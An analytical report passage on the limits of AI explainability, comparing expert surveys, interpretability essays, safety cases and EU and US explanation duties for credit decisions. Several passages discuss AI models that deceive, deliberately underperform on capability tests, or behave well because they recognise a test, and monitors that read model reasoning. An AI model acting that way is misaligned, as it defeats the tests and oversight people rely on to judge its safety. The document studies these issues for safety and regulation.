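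Organisations can also reduce over-reliance without better explanations, for example by making people consider the evidence before they see the advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) goes further by combining judgements that people and the AI have made independently. This method was more accurate than explained advice in 11 of 16 experimental conditions, which covered 1,423 people and 50,390 decisions. For expert dermatologists, explained advice was no better than plain advice, while the combined judgements were 3 percentage points more accurate. The method did worse on the fake hotel reviews, where people's own judgements were little better than guesses.

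The evidence for entry 8 is "measured", and it is strong enough to reject the assumption that an explanation will protect people from a faulty model. It does not support a single figure for how much explanations help or harm, because the effect depends on whether people can check the explanation and whether it contains anything new to them. Explanations can also have drawbacks that accuracy does not measure. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a review that includes 20 papers on explainability, reports that some explanations increased mental effort or slowed people down.

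### One refused loan and three explanations

Nearly all of these experiments give an explanation to one kind of person, who has to accept or reject advice. In practice, several people may need to understand the same decision for different purposes. Afroogh and colleagues point out that a model can be opaque in different ways to its developers, subject experts and ordinary users, so making it clear to one group doesn't necessarily make it clear to the others.

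Suppose a bank's model accepts applicants who score at least 60 points, and refuses a woman who scores 54. She has £5,000 in savings but left that box blank, and the bank's software recorded £0. Each £1,000 of savings, up to a limit, adds two points, so the model would have accepted her with £3,000 recorded.

| Person | Question | Useful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Can I correct or change something? | "We recorded your savings as £0. With £3,000 you would have been accepted." |
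| Validator, who checks the bank's models | Does the model treat applicants soundly in general? | Of 10,000 applications, 800 had a blank savings box. The model refused 45% of these and 20% of the rest. |
| Engineer | Where did the error come from? | A log showing that version 4.2 of the software changed a blank to a zero before the model ran |

The applicant's explanation is correct and she can see from it what to do, but it would be the same if she had truthfully entered £0. The engineer therefore cannot tell from it that the software caused the error, and the validator cannot tell whether the problem affects one person or hundreds. The validator's figures show a pattern worth investigating, but they do not establish that this applicant's refusal was a mistake, because people who leave the box blank might really have less money. The engineer's log identifies the fault but does not show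 how much money the applicant needed.

The bank could keep one accurate record of the decision and prepare a separate explanation from it for each person. This would be more practical than giving everyone all three explanations, because the applicant would then have to find the one useful sentence among figures and software records, and the bank might have good reasons not to show her its internal logs. The bank would need to test each explanation with the people who will use it, for example by checking whether applicants spot the incorrect entry, validators notice the unusual refusal rate, and engineers locate the fault.

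The evidence for entry 9 is mostly "reported by users" and "argued". The practitioners who struggled to explain results to end users are an example of the first. The radiologists' varied reactions are also useful, but they concern different explanations shown to one profession rather than one explanation shown to different audiences. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists too little testing with the intended users among the main problems in the research, along with poorly described tasks and studies without a realistic context. A result from online volunteers therefore gives a bank little idea of whether its own applicants or validators would understand an explanation.

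## Ranking limitations by their importance for safety

An applicant can lose a loan because of an unclear explanation. If the people overseeing an advanced AI system misunderstand it, far more people could be harmed. Anyone ranking limitations by their importance for safety therefore has to consider how much harm each one could cause, but severity alone does not determine where research money should go.

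Limitations can be ranked by how much harm they contribute to, which matters to an overseer deciding what to worry about, or by how much harm research on them would prevent, which matters to a funder. These rankings can differ. Suppose one limitation contributes to $1 billion of harm a year, and a research programme would reduce that harm by 1%. Another contributes to $100 million of harm a year, and a programme of the same cost would halve it. The first limitation contributes to ten times as much harm, but the second programme prevents five times as much ($50 million against $10 million). Two expert surveys, one on research priorities and one on AI risks, come close to making these comparisons, though neither used the catalogue's ten entries.

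### What research money could achieve

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) ranked areas of technical research on AI reliability and security in *Expert Survey*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They divided the field into 105 areas in 20 categories and invited 515 researchers, most of whom had written papers on those areas, to rate them. Fifty-three responded between December 2024 and March 2025. Each chose the categories they knew about and rated the areas within them, which produced 546 assessments, or about five per area.

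Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area on a scale from 1 to 5:

- **Importance:** solving the area's main problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion of economic damage.
- **Tractability:** an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

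O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's mean importance rating by its mean tractability rating to get a "promise score", with a maximum of 25. They ranked only the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on each question. The table shows seven of these areas. The catalogue entries beside them are approximate matches, because the survey lists kinds of research rather than limitations.

| Research area | Closest catalogue entry | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Rank |
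|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 7. Missing definitions and tests | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 | 13 |
| Transparency | 10. Lack of access | 4.13 | 3.63 | 14.95 | 29 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 6. Unreliable stated reasoning | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.81 | 39 |
| Explainability | 1. Unfaithful explanation | 4.00 | 3.43 | 13.71 | 40 |
| Interpretability foundations | 5. Incomplete coverage | 3.38 | 3.43 | 11.57 | 55 |
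| Human-AI interaction and collaboration | 8. No gain in human decisions | 3.20 | 3.50 | 11.20 | 57 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 5. Incomplete coverage | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.86 | 60 |

"Validating" here means developing criteria and benchmarks to assess whether interpretability methods are reliable, and checking that the methods still work when researchers use them to change a model. "Eliciting latent knowledge" means finding information that a model contains but does not reveal in its outputs. Feature and circuit analysis covers much of the work on sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing.

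Taken at face value, the scores suggest that a funder should pay for tests of existing interpretability methods before more analysis of features and circuits. This fits the view of Moshkovitz and colleagues that researchers have built too many methods and tested too few. But most of the ten highest-ranked areas, such as testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, concern dangerous capabilities. The online summary, IAPS's *Expert Survey*, does not mention interpretability. It advises funders with less than $10 million to start with dangerous-capability tests, oversight tools, and research on groups of interacting AI agents.

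The definition of tractability also affects the order. Eliciting latent knowledge has the second-highest importance in the table, but drops below transparency because respondents doubted that $10 million would achieve much in two years. O'Brien and colleagues list it among the areas that may need larger and longer programmes, so the promise scores may not apply to a government that could spend $200 million over ten years.

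### How firm the order is

The gap between validation and circuit analysis is large, but few people rated either. Eight people rated the importance of validation, with a mean of 4.38 and a variance of 0.55. Seven rated the importance of circuit analysis, with a mean of 3.43 and a variance of 2.95. (The variance measures how widely ratings are spread around their mean.) If the two sets of ratings are independent, the standard error of the difference is

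$$\sqrt{\frac{0.55}{8} + \frac{2.95}{7}} \approx 0.70$$

The difference between the means is 0.95, about 1.4 times its standard error. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.7 to 2.6, so a larger group of similar experts might well have rated circuit analysis as more important.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Both areas belong to the same category, and respondents chose whole categories, so largely the same people probably rated both. If people who rated one area highly also tended to rate the other highly, the true standard error would be smaller. If seven people rated both areas, a correlation of 0.5 would reduce it to about 0.56, which still leaves the order uncertain. A negative correlation would make it larger.

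The published figures contain something more interesting than the difference in means. Because every rating was a whole number from 1 to 5, only a few sets of ratings fit each mean and variance. For validation, there is only one possibility: four people gave it a 5, three gave it a 4 and one gave it a 3. For circuit analysis, there are two:

- 5, 5, 5, 4, 2, 2, 1
- 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 1, 1

In either case, nobody chose the neutral rating of 3. Four or five of the seven agreed that solving the problems of circuit analysis would significantly reduce severe harm, and the rest disagreed. The mean of 3.43 looks like mild approval, but none of them expressed that view. If one person who rated circuit analysis 1 had rated it 5 instead, its promise score would have risen from 10.86 to 12.67 and its rank from 60th to 49th.

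Validation is among the five areas with the strongest agreement in the survey, while circuit analysis has the second-strongest disagreement. The survey is therefore better evidence that experts agree about validation than that they consider circuit analysis unimportant. A funder could reasonably treat validation as a safe choice and circuit analysis as a riskier one, since informed people disagree about it.

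The answers may also depend on which experts respond. A separate category included "mechanistic understanding and limits of LLM reasoning", which overlaps with circuit analysis since both examine how a language model reaches its answers. All three people who rated its importance gave it a 5, and it ranked 12th, just above validation. Perhaps the wording made it sound more important, or perhaps people who study reasoning value this work more than people who study interpretability. With three respondents in one group and seven in the other, it is impossible to tell which.

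### Areas the survey could not rank

O'Brien and colleagues left 29 areas out of the ranking because they had too few ratings. These include all six on fairness, all four on accountability and all five on privacy. One of the accountability areas, auditing mechanisms, is the closest match to lack of access because it includes ways of giving auditors secure access to sensitive data. Someone who looked only at the published table might mistakenly conclude that the missing areas had scored badly.

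The choice of respondents may partly explain these gaps. Of the 43 who described their background, 84% worked mainly in machine learning or computer science and 7% in public policy or governance. O'Brien and colleagues invited experts in every category. In February 2025 they contacted another 45 people in the neglected categories, but some categories still drew few responses.

The definition of importance also excludes many harms that poor explanations cause. For example, a lender that wrongly refused 50,000 people and cost each of them $2,000 would do $100 million of damage, a hundredth of the survey's threshold. The problem of explanations suiting the wrong audience might matter a great deal to those applicants and still score low. This is reasonable in a survey about severe harm, but the scores cannot be used to rank explainability's limitations in general.

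### Where opacity stands among AI risks

The other survey concerns danger more directly. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about the 24 subdomains of *The AI risk repository*, including "lack of transparency or interpretability". The team, led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, used the Delphi method, in which experts rated the risks, read each other's anonymous ratings and reasons, and could then change their answers. Three rounds ran between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

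For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of financial loss or something comparable, such as a global collapse of democracy. They did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments add no new safeguards, and then assuming that companies and governments take practical, cost-effective measures.

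The five risks with the highest expected severity were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. Lack of transparency or interpretability was not among them, nor among the five risks that experts most often chose when asked for their three greatest concerns. If companies and governments take practical measures, the experts estimated that lack of transparency or interpretability has between a 5% and 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with about 12% for dangerous capabilities.

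Lack of expertise does not explain this result, since 163 of the 272 experts claimed relevant knowledge of transparency or interpretability, more than for any other risk. Still, the exact order of the risks deserves little weight, because the mean severities of the top five range only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale and the experts had no track record as forecasters. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their peers.

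More seriously, the experts disagreed about whether opacity is a separate risk. One gave it only a small chance of causing harm, writing that a lack of transparency has no meaningful effect on society in itself because other risks on the list already cover the harm it leads to. Another named it as a top concern because, without interpretability, nobody can know whether a model is lying. These two experts might agree about what will happen and still give very different ratings.

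The experts put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones, at about 17% without new safeguards. If such a catastrophe happened because overseers could not see what a model was planning, one expert might count it under opacity and another only under misalignment. Adding the two risks together would count it twice, which could greatly overstate the total.

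The rating for opacity is therefore a poor measure of how useful better explanations would be. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for general readers, calls for stronger safeguards, enforceable rules and international coordination, but not specifically for more explainable models. Yet the survey's definition of opacity includes difficulty in enforcing compliance and holding people accountable, so better explanations could reduce other risks even if experts ranked opacity near the bottom.

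The survey also does not show where research money would do most good, because Saeri and colleagues did not ask how tractable each risk was. Expected severity fell for all 24 risks when experts assumed practical safeguards, but a larger fall does not necessarily mean a risk is easier to reduce, because the risks that started highest had further to fall.

### Amodei's case for urgency

The experts who disagreed about circuit analysis answered anonymously, so their reasons are unknown. Three essays published soon after the IAPS survey closed suggest why well-informed people might rate it a 1 or a 5.

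Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that developers need to understand AI systems before they become very powerful, which he expects to happen soon. Training could unintentionally give a system a tendency to deceive. Ordinary tests might miss it, since the system could behave well whenever it detected signs of a test. Amodei wants something like a brain scan for AI that would look for such tendencies without relying on the model's outputs. He set Anthropic the goal of developing interpretability methods by 2027 that can reliably detect most problems with a model.

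The best part of this argument is that examining a model's internals could provide an independent check. If developers train a model until it passes a behavioural test, passing becomes weaker evidence of safety, because the model may have learned only to pass the test. An internal examination that they never use in training does not have this weakness. In the blackmail scenario, for example, only work on Claude Sonnet 4.5's internals revealed that it had behaved well partly because it recognised that it was being tested.

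On this view, incomplete coverage should come first. A scan that misses half of a model's computation may miss the part that matters, and the developer would not know. Unreliable stated reasoning would probably come second, because that reasoning is the obvious substitute if the scan fails.

The argument is a weaker case for relying on interpretability soon. A reliable scan would be extremely valuable, but it may not be achievable by 2027. As of October 2026, researchers still cannot estimate how much relevant computation their methods miss. Someone could accept everything Amodei says about the danger and still expect $10 million to achieve little, which would justify rating importance high and tractability low.

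### Nanda's case for practical tests

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's work on mechanistic interpretability, doubts that it will become reliable enough to rule out deception. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that current methods leave too much of a model unexplained. Finding a deceptive mechanism would be strong evidence of a problem, but a search that finds none could have missed one in the unexplained part.

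Nanda does not expect interpretability or any other approach to be highly reliable, so he would combine several imperfect ones, including interpretability. Suppose a behavioural test misses 20% of deceptive models and an internal probe misses 30%. If their failures are independent, the two together miss only 6%. But if the probe misses every model that the test misses, the two together still miss 20%. The probe's value therefore depends on what it catches that the test does not, as well as on its own accuracy.

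Later in 2025, Nanda and his colleagues proposed a more practical programme in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They recommend choosing a problem that matters for safety, measuring progress on a concrete task and trying simple methods before complicated ones. Their experience with sparse autoencoders, which did worse than a simple linear probe at detecting harmful requests, helps explain this advice.

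On this view, missing definitions and tests would rank first, because researchers cannot tell which methods belong in the combination without testing them. This is close to the survey's result, in which validation ranked above every other area in its category. The main objection is that testing on practical tasks may favour the wrong methods. Researchers know the answer to a test task in advance, whereas a method for detecting deception is most valuable when nobody suspects deception. If funders had demanded practical results from the start, researchers might never have developed some of the tools they now use to investigate unexpected behaviour.

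### Hendrycks's case against the mechanistic approach

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue that years of trying to explain neural networks through their smallest parts have produced disappointing results. They consider this a sign that the approach is wrong, not that it needs more time. A large model may depend on so many interacting parts that any explanation short enough for a person to understand would be inaccurate.

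They prefer to work from the top down, looking for patterns across many neurons that correspond to something general, such as honesty, and then trying to monitor or change those patterns. Similarly, a weather forecaster can predict a storm from temperature and pressure without following every molecule of air. The success of the linear probe, which needs no account of individual circuits, supports this view.

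Hendrycks and Hiscott do not rank the catalogue's entries, but their argument makes uninformative explanations the main concern. A correct description of one circuit may not help an overseer judge whether the whole model will behave safely. A funder who shares their doubt that studying more circuits can fix incomplete coverage would rank that limitation near the bottom, even though it is dangerous.

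Their argument is strongest against the hope of a complete, readable account of a large model. It is weaker against narrower uses, because the Dallas example from Lindsey and colleagues shows that some mechanisms are simple enough to understand. The two approaches have also become harder to tell apart. The J-lens, developed by researchers who also trace circuits, reads general concepts such as "fake" from activity across a whole layer, much as Hendrycks would like.

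Nobody holding any of the three positions claims that current methods can show that an advanced model is free of deception. They disagree mainly about tractability, meaning whether further research could get close enough to be worth its cost. Better evidence could settle part of this disagreement. For example, one team could train twenty models, hide a dangerous tendency in ten of them, and ask other teams to find those ten with and without interpretability tools. If teams using the tools repeatedly found tendencies that behavioural tests missed, Amodei's view would become more convincing. If simple probes worked as well as circuit tracing, a funder would have less reason to pay for circuit tracing.

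### What developers' safety cases rest on

A limitation's importance for safety also depends on how much people rely on explanations when deciding whether an AI system is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, describes four kinds of argument, which depend on explanations to different degrees.

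| Argument | Main evidence | Where explanations matter |
|---|---|---|
| The system is not capable of causing a catastrophe | Tests of its capabilities | Checking that it did not deliberately underperform |
| Safeguards would stop it | Monitoring, restricted permissions and attempts to defeat the safeguards | Monitors that read its written reasoning or internal activity |
| It would behave well even though it could do harm | Behavioural tests and knowledge of its training | Checking why it behaved well |
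| Trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe | Evidence that the advisers are reliable | Checking the advisers' reasons |

The first argument depends least on explanations, because if a model cannot complete any step of a dangerous task, the reason hardly matters. But this argument becomes unavailable as models become more capable, so developers have to rely more on the other arguments. Explanations therefore become more important for safety even if the methods for producing them stay the same.

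Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, concludes that the risk of the model sabotaging its developer or users is very low but not negligible. The argument rests mainly on behavioural tests, monitoring and the practical obstacles that a misaligned model would face. Evidence from inside the model helps to check the tests. If that evidence were wrong, the argument would be weaker but would still hold.

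Written reasoning may matter more for safety, because a monitor can read it while the model works. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, so this safeguard may be less reliable. How serious that is depends on whether other safeguards would catch the same problems. A company that also restricted the model's permissions and checked its actions would lose less protection than one that relied mostly on reading its reasoning.

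A sceptic could say that the limitations of interpretability cannot be very dangerous, because it plays a modest role in these arguments and developers do not depend on it much. A supporter of Amodei could reply that developers depend on behavioural tests only because they lack something better, and that a model could defeat those tests by recognising them. Both could be right at different times, because the limitations do little direct damage while other evidence is adequate but become serious when that evidence fails.

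### Three criteria for safety

The two surveys and the essays suggest three criteria for judging how dangerous a limitation is.

**Severity** is how much harm could follow if people believed a misleading explanation or failed to get a useful one. It depends on the use as well as the method, so it should be judged for a particular decision, such as releasing a model to the public or accepting a diagnosis. The MIT survey provides rough estimates for whole categories of risk, but a limitation's severity includes only the harm that a better explanation could have prevented.

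**Dependence on the explanation** is how far the decision would change without it. A simple test is to remove the explanation from the safety case and see whether the conclusion still follows. If it does, a fault in the explanation matters less. If the case has an obvious gap that only a better explanation could fill, the limitation is dangerous even though nobody currently relies on the method.

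**Availability of other evidence** is whether something else would reveal the problem in time. The number of alternatives matters less than whether they fail in different circumstances. Ten behavioural tests may be little better than one if a model can recognise them all as tests, while a limit on the model's permissions may work whether or not the model can recognise tests.

The same criteria can rank two limitations differently depending on the use. In a hospital, a doctor may follow a persuasive explanation of a wrong diagnosis within minutes, before any other test comes back. The failure of explanations to improve human decisions would rank high on all three criteria there. Before the public release of an advanced model, a team has weeks to run other tests, so one unhelpful explanation matters less. Incomplete coverage and unreliable stated reasoning matter more, because both could hide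 deception that the other tests miss.

Unstable and conflicting explanations would usually rank lower for such a release because, although they can mislead people, an overseer can often detect them by rerunning a method or comparing it with another. The lack of tests for explanations is harder to rank. It does not directly cause a catastrophe, but it leaves overseers unable to tell which explanations to trust, so its importance depends on how much the safety case relies on explanations.

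Lack of access affects the third criterion for every other entry. A developer who doubts an explanation can examine the model, search its training data or run thousands of tests. An outside auditor without access may be unable to do any of these, so a fault that is a minor inconvenience to the developer could leave the auditor with no reliable evidence. For external oversight, lack of access may therefore belong near the top of the ranking, even though the IAPS survey drew too few ratings to rank auditing.

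## Ranking limitations by what law and supervisors require

A ranking for regulation starts from what each legal duty requires and puts first the limitations that would stop an organisation from meeting it. A lender that must give a refused applicant a reason, for example, usually can't offset a weak explanation with better monitoring or tighter permissions, as a developer making a safety case can. Monitoring might show that the lender's model is accurate on average, but the applicant would still not have a reason for the refusal.

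### A duty is a condition to meet

Suppose a bank rates two credit models from 0 to 10 on accuracy, cost and how well the bank can give reasons for the model's decisions, then adds up each model's ratings.

| Model | Accuracy | Cost | Reasons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 9 | 8 | 1 | 18 |
| Simple points table | 7 | 5 | 5 | 17 |

The neural network ranks first. But if the law requires specific reasons, and a rating below 4 means the bank cannot supply them, the bank is not allowed to use the network. It has to exclude every model rated below 4 before comparing the rest. Giving more weight to reasons would not reliably exclude those models, because a large enough gain in accuracy could still outweigh a low rating.

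Likewise, a limitation that blocks compliance ranks above one that does not, even if it causes less harm. Once the bank has met the condition, further improvement has no legal value, though applicants may still benefit from it. The condition applies only to the organisations, decisions and dates that the law covers.

The legal threshold can be hard to identify. Laws use words such as "meaningful" and "sufficiently transparent", and a court may decide what they require only years after a bank has chosen its model. This makes compliance uncertain, but it doesn't allow the bank to choose a more accurate model if it can't give reasons for the model's decisions.

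### Three articles of the EU AI Act

The AI Act's main duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including credit assessment, and Annex I lists product laws, such as those on medical devices. The Act distinguishes a system's provider, which develops it, from its deployer, which uses it.

Article 13 covers what providers must give deployers. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, an online edition of the text, a system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. It must also come with "concise, complete, correct and clear" instructions, which must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". A provider whose system generates no explanations could therefore still comply if deployers can interpret the output in some other way.

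Lack of access would block compliance with Article 13 most directly, because a deployer without documentation can interpret little of the system's output. Instructions that only an engineer can follow would also fail to comply. Unfaithful explanations are a subtler problem because they can make the instructions incorrect. This happens if a bank receives instructions that describe an attribution tool as showing why the model refused someone, when the tool does not show this.

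Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to over-reliance, interpret the output correctly and override it. The most relevant limitation is the failure of explanations to improve human decisions. Clinicians who saw heat maps still followed biased advice, so a provider that gave overseers only a heat map would have a weak case for compliance. However, Article 14 requires providers to make good oversight possible, not to guarantee good decisions, so one experiment in which explanations didn't help would not prove a breach.

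For most kinds of Annex III system, the European Commission's *Article 86* gives anyone significantly affected by a decision based on the system a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer. The explanations must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. BEUC, a European consumer organisation that campaigned for this right, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision.

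The wording allows a narrower reading, because it refers to the elements of the decision and not to the workings of the model. A bank might write, "Your credit score counted for most of our decision, and it was below our limit." If courts also require the bank to explain what lowered the score, an unfaithful explanation would block compliance. So would unreliable stated reasoning, if a language model assessed the application and the bank copied its reasons into the letter. Incomplete coverage would matter much less, because the bank does not owe the applicant an account of the whole model.

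### What the 2026 Omnibus postponed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Articles 13 and 14, which now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I. According to the National Law Review, credit assessment is an Annex III use. One official reason for the delay was that technical standards were late. The lack of agreed tests, which already made compliance uncertain, therefore also helped to postpone the duties.

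The start date of Article 86 is less clear. The article is in a chapter that the Omnibus did not postpone, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the date as 2 August 2026. But the right applies only if a system is high-risk, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not yet apply. On the most natural reading, applicants cannot use the right before December 2027, though a court could disagree.

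Even then, many high-risk systems may be exempt, because the Omnibus excludes those already on the market before the relevant date unless their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers new units of the same model. A bank that buys a credit model in 2027 and never changes it could apparently still be using it in 2032 without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption gives private lenders a reason not to improve an old model, because doing so could bring it under the Act.

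### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them, so applicants in the EU do not have to wait for the AI Act. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) describes the leading case, C-203/22, in which an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had rated her credit standing too low. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, so the right is not limited to large loans.

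According to a passage quoted by the data protection blog datenschutz notizen, the Court ruled that the company has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The word "actually" rules out a justification that the system did not use, although TS 6254 would accept one. A company therefore cannot comply by giving an unfaithful explanation.

Disclosing the algorithm would not be enough, because the explanation also has to be concise and intelligible. An explanation written for the wrong audience also fails to comply, even if it is accurate. But the Court accepted that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have altered the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. Günther and colleagues proved that such an explanation can leave most of the model's behaviour undetermined, but it may still give the applicant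 what the law requires.

The case also limits companies' grounds for refusing to explain a score. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, an earlier judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA established that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. A person can therefore ask the company that calculated the score for an explanation. A trade secret does not automatically defeat that request. According to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), a company that claims a trade secret has to inform an authority or court, which then balances the interests. This allows an independent body to examine the secret, though the applicant might never see it.

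Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation only where other EU law does not already provide one. It will probably extend that right mainly to decisions in which a bank employee weighs an AI system's output and makes the final choice, because the GDPR right covers decisions that are automated or depend heavily on an automated score.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

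The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to the specific reasons for the refusal. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender cannot simply say that she did not meet its internal standards or that her score was too low. It must give the principal reasons, and the official commentary requires these to describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. Unfaithful explanations are therefore as much of an obstacle in the US as in the EU.

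In other respects the US duty is easier to meet. A lender may write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short or why it mattered. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is also unlikely to help the applicant. An applicant could receive a lawful notice and still not know what to change, so an uninformative explanation does not necessarily prevent compliance.

The commentary even permits some conflicting explanations, because it accepts two ways to find the main reasons when a model awards points. If the pass mark is 40 points and an applicant scores 32, the lender can compare her with people who only just passed or with all applicants.

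| Factor | Her points | Average among those who just passed | Average among all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 12 | 18 | 15 |
| Repayment record | 20 | 22 | 27 |

Compared with people who just passed, she is 6 points behind on income and 2 on her record. Compared with everyone, she is 3 points behind on income and 7 on her record. The leading reason is income under the first method and her record under the second, and either method is acceptable. With a dozen factors and room to list only four, the choice of method could determine which reasons she sees.

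In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation B, stated in a circular that a lender cannot use a model's complexity as an excuse for withholding specific reasons. An agency can withdraw a circular, but the duty to give reasons comes from an Act of Congress, and refused applicants can sue to enforce it. A lender in late 2026 would be unwise to stop giving reasons if the agency changed its guidance or priorities.

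### Which limitations come first for a lender

The table matches each duty with the limitations most likely to prevent compliance. The matches are judgements, because none of these laws uses the catalogue's terms.

| Duty | Who has to explain what | Limitations most likely to block compliance | Applies to lenders from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider enables the deployer to interpret the output | Lack of access; wrong audience | December 2027 |
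| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider enables overseers to understand and override the system | No gain in human decisions; lack of access | December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer tells the person the system's role and the decision's main elements | Unfaithful explanation; wrong audience; unreliable stated reasoning | Probably December 2027 |
| GDPR | Company tells the person how it actually used their data | Unfaithful explanation; wrong audience | Already applies |
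| US credit law | Lender tells the applicant the principal reasons | Unfaithful explanation; lack of access | Already applies |

For a lender, unfaithful explanation ranks first. A lender that gives a false reason cannot meet either of the duties already in force, and presenting the reason better does not make it true. Lack of access and wrong audience rank next. Unstable explanation ranks slightly lower, because a changed explanation does not itself break the law. But if a new random seed changes the main reason in a refusal letter, the lender will find it hard to prove that either version was the principal reason. Incomplete coverage ranks near the bottom, although it is among the most serious limitations when a developer releases an advanced model.

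### How strict model-risk rules could exclude complex models

Bank supervisors, unlike refused applicants, want to know whether a bank understands its models well enough to rely on them. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) consider this problem in *Managing explanations*, a paper for the Financial Stability Institute (FSI), part of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. The paper gives its authors' own views, which do not bind any supervisor.

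They list five limits of current explanation techniques, without ranking them.

| Limit in the FSI paper | What can go wrong | Closest catalogue entry |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | The explanation may misrepresent the model's decision | Unfaithful explanation |
| Instability and sensitivity | A small change in the data can alter the explanation drastically | Unstable explanation |
| Inability to generalise | The explanation may not hold for a wider population | Uninformative explanation |
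| No ground truth | Nobody has a universally accepted measure of correctness or completeness | Missing definitions and tests |
| Misleading interpretations | A misleading explanation can look plausible | Unfaithful explanation; no gain in human decisions |

These limits matter to supervisors because of model-risk rules, which are meant to prevent losses from faulty or misused models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed six sets of guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US. Few of the guidelines mention explainability, but many of their requirements depend on it. Boards have to understand a model well enough to challenge it, developers have to document its logic, and independent validators have to judge whether it is conceptually sound.

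A validator who applied these rules strictly might never approve a deep neural network, because nobody can conclusively attribute its output to particular combinations of inputs. Complexity raises a model's risk rating, and a higher rating brings more frequent and intensive checks, so the models that are hardest to explain face the most demanding examination. Rules on capital, the money a bank must have available to absorb losses, require "plausible and intuitive" results, but an AI model might produce an unintuitive estimate that later proves more accurate. CDBF's *Explainability of an AI system*, a Swiss commentary on the paper, concludes that strict application effectively prohibits the most advanced models.

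### The FSI paper's proposals

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest requiring more explainability when more is at stake. An internal search tool would need less than a model that decides who gets a mortgage. A bank would have to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one, for example by comparing how they perform in very different scenarios. The bank might also need several explanation methods, since one may not serve everybody.

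Their boldest proposal would let a supervisor allow a model that falls somewhat short of the explainability standard if it clearly and significantly outperforms simpler ones. In return, the bank would add safeguards such as frequent stability tests, closer monitoring, human oversight and automatic "circuit breakers" that halt the model in extreme conditions. For uses with a large potential impact, the bank would also have to be ready to stop using the model quickly if it found a flaw.

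For models that calculate capital, they suggest allowing complex AI only for certain risks and exposures, or setting a stricter output floor. An output floor limits how far a bank's own model can reduce its capital requirement. Suppose the standard method values a bank's risks at €1,000 million, its AI model values them at €600 million, and it needs capital equal to 8% of the total. Without a floor, using the AI model would reduce the requirement from €80 million to €48 million.

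| Rule | Value the bank has to use | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| No floor | €600 million | €48 million |
| Basel III floor of 72.5% | €725 million | €58 million |
| Hypothetical stricter floor of 85% | €850 million | €68 million |

The floor works without any explanation of the model. If the AI has badly underestimated the risk, the stricter floor leaves the bank with €20 million more capital than the model alone would. But the floor also means an accurate model saves the bank less, so the bank has less reason to develop one.

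This seems a sensible approach to capital, where the main concern is the size of a possible error, but it is less convincing for the waivers. A supervisor can grant one only if the "explainability gap" is limited, and because there is no accepted measure of a correct explanation, banks and supervisors may disagree about how large the gap is. Human oversight is also a doubtful substitute, since people often miss an AI's errors even when they have an explanation. A waiver from a banking supervisor also would not release the bank from its duties to applicants, so a mortgage model could satisfy every safeguard and still leave the bank unable to write a lawful refusal letter.

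### Rudin's case for interpretable models

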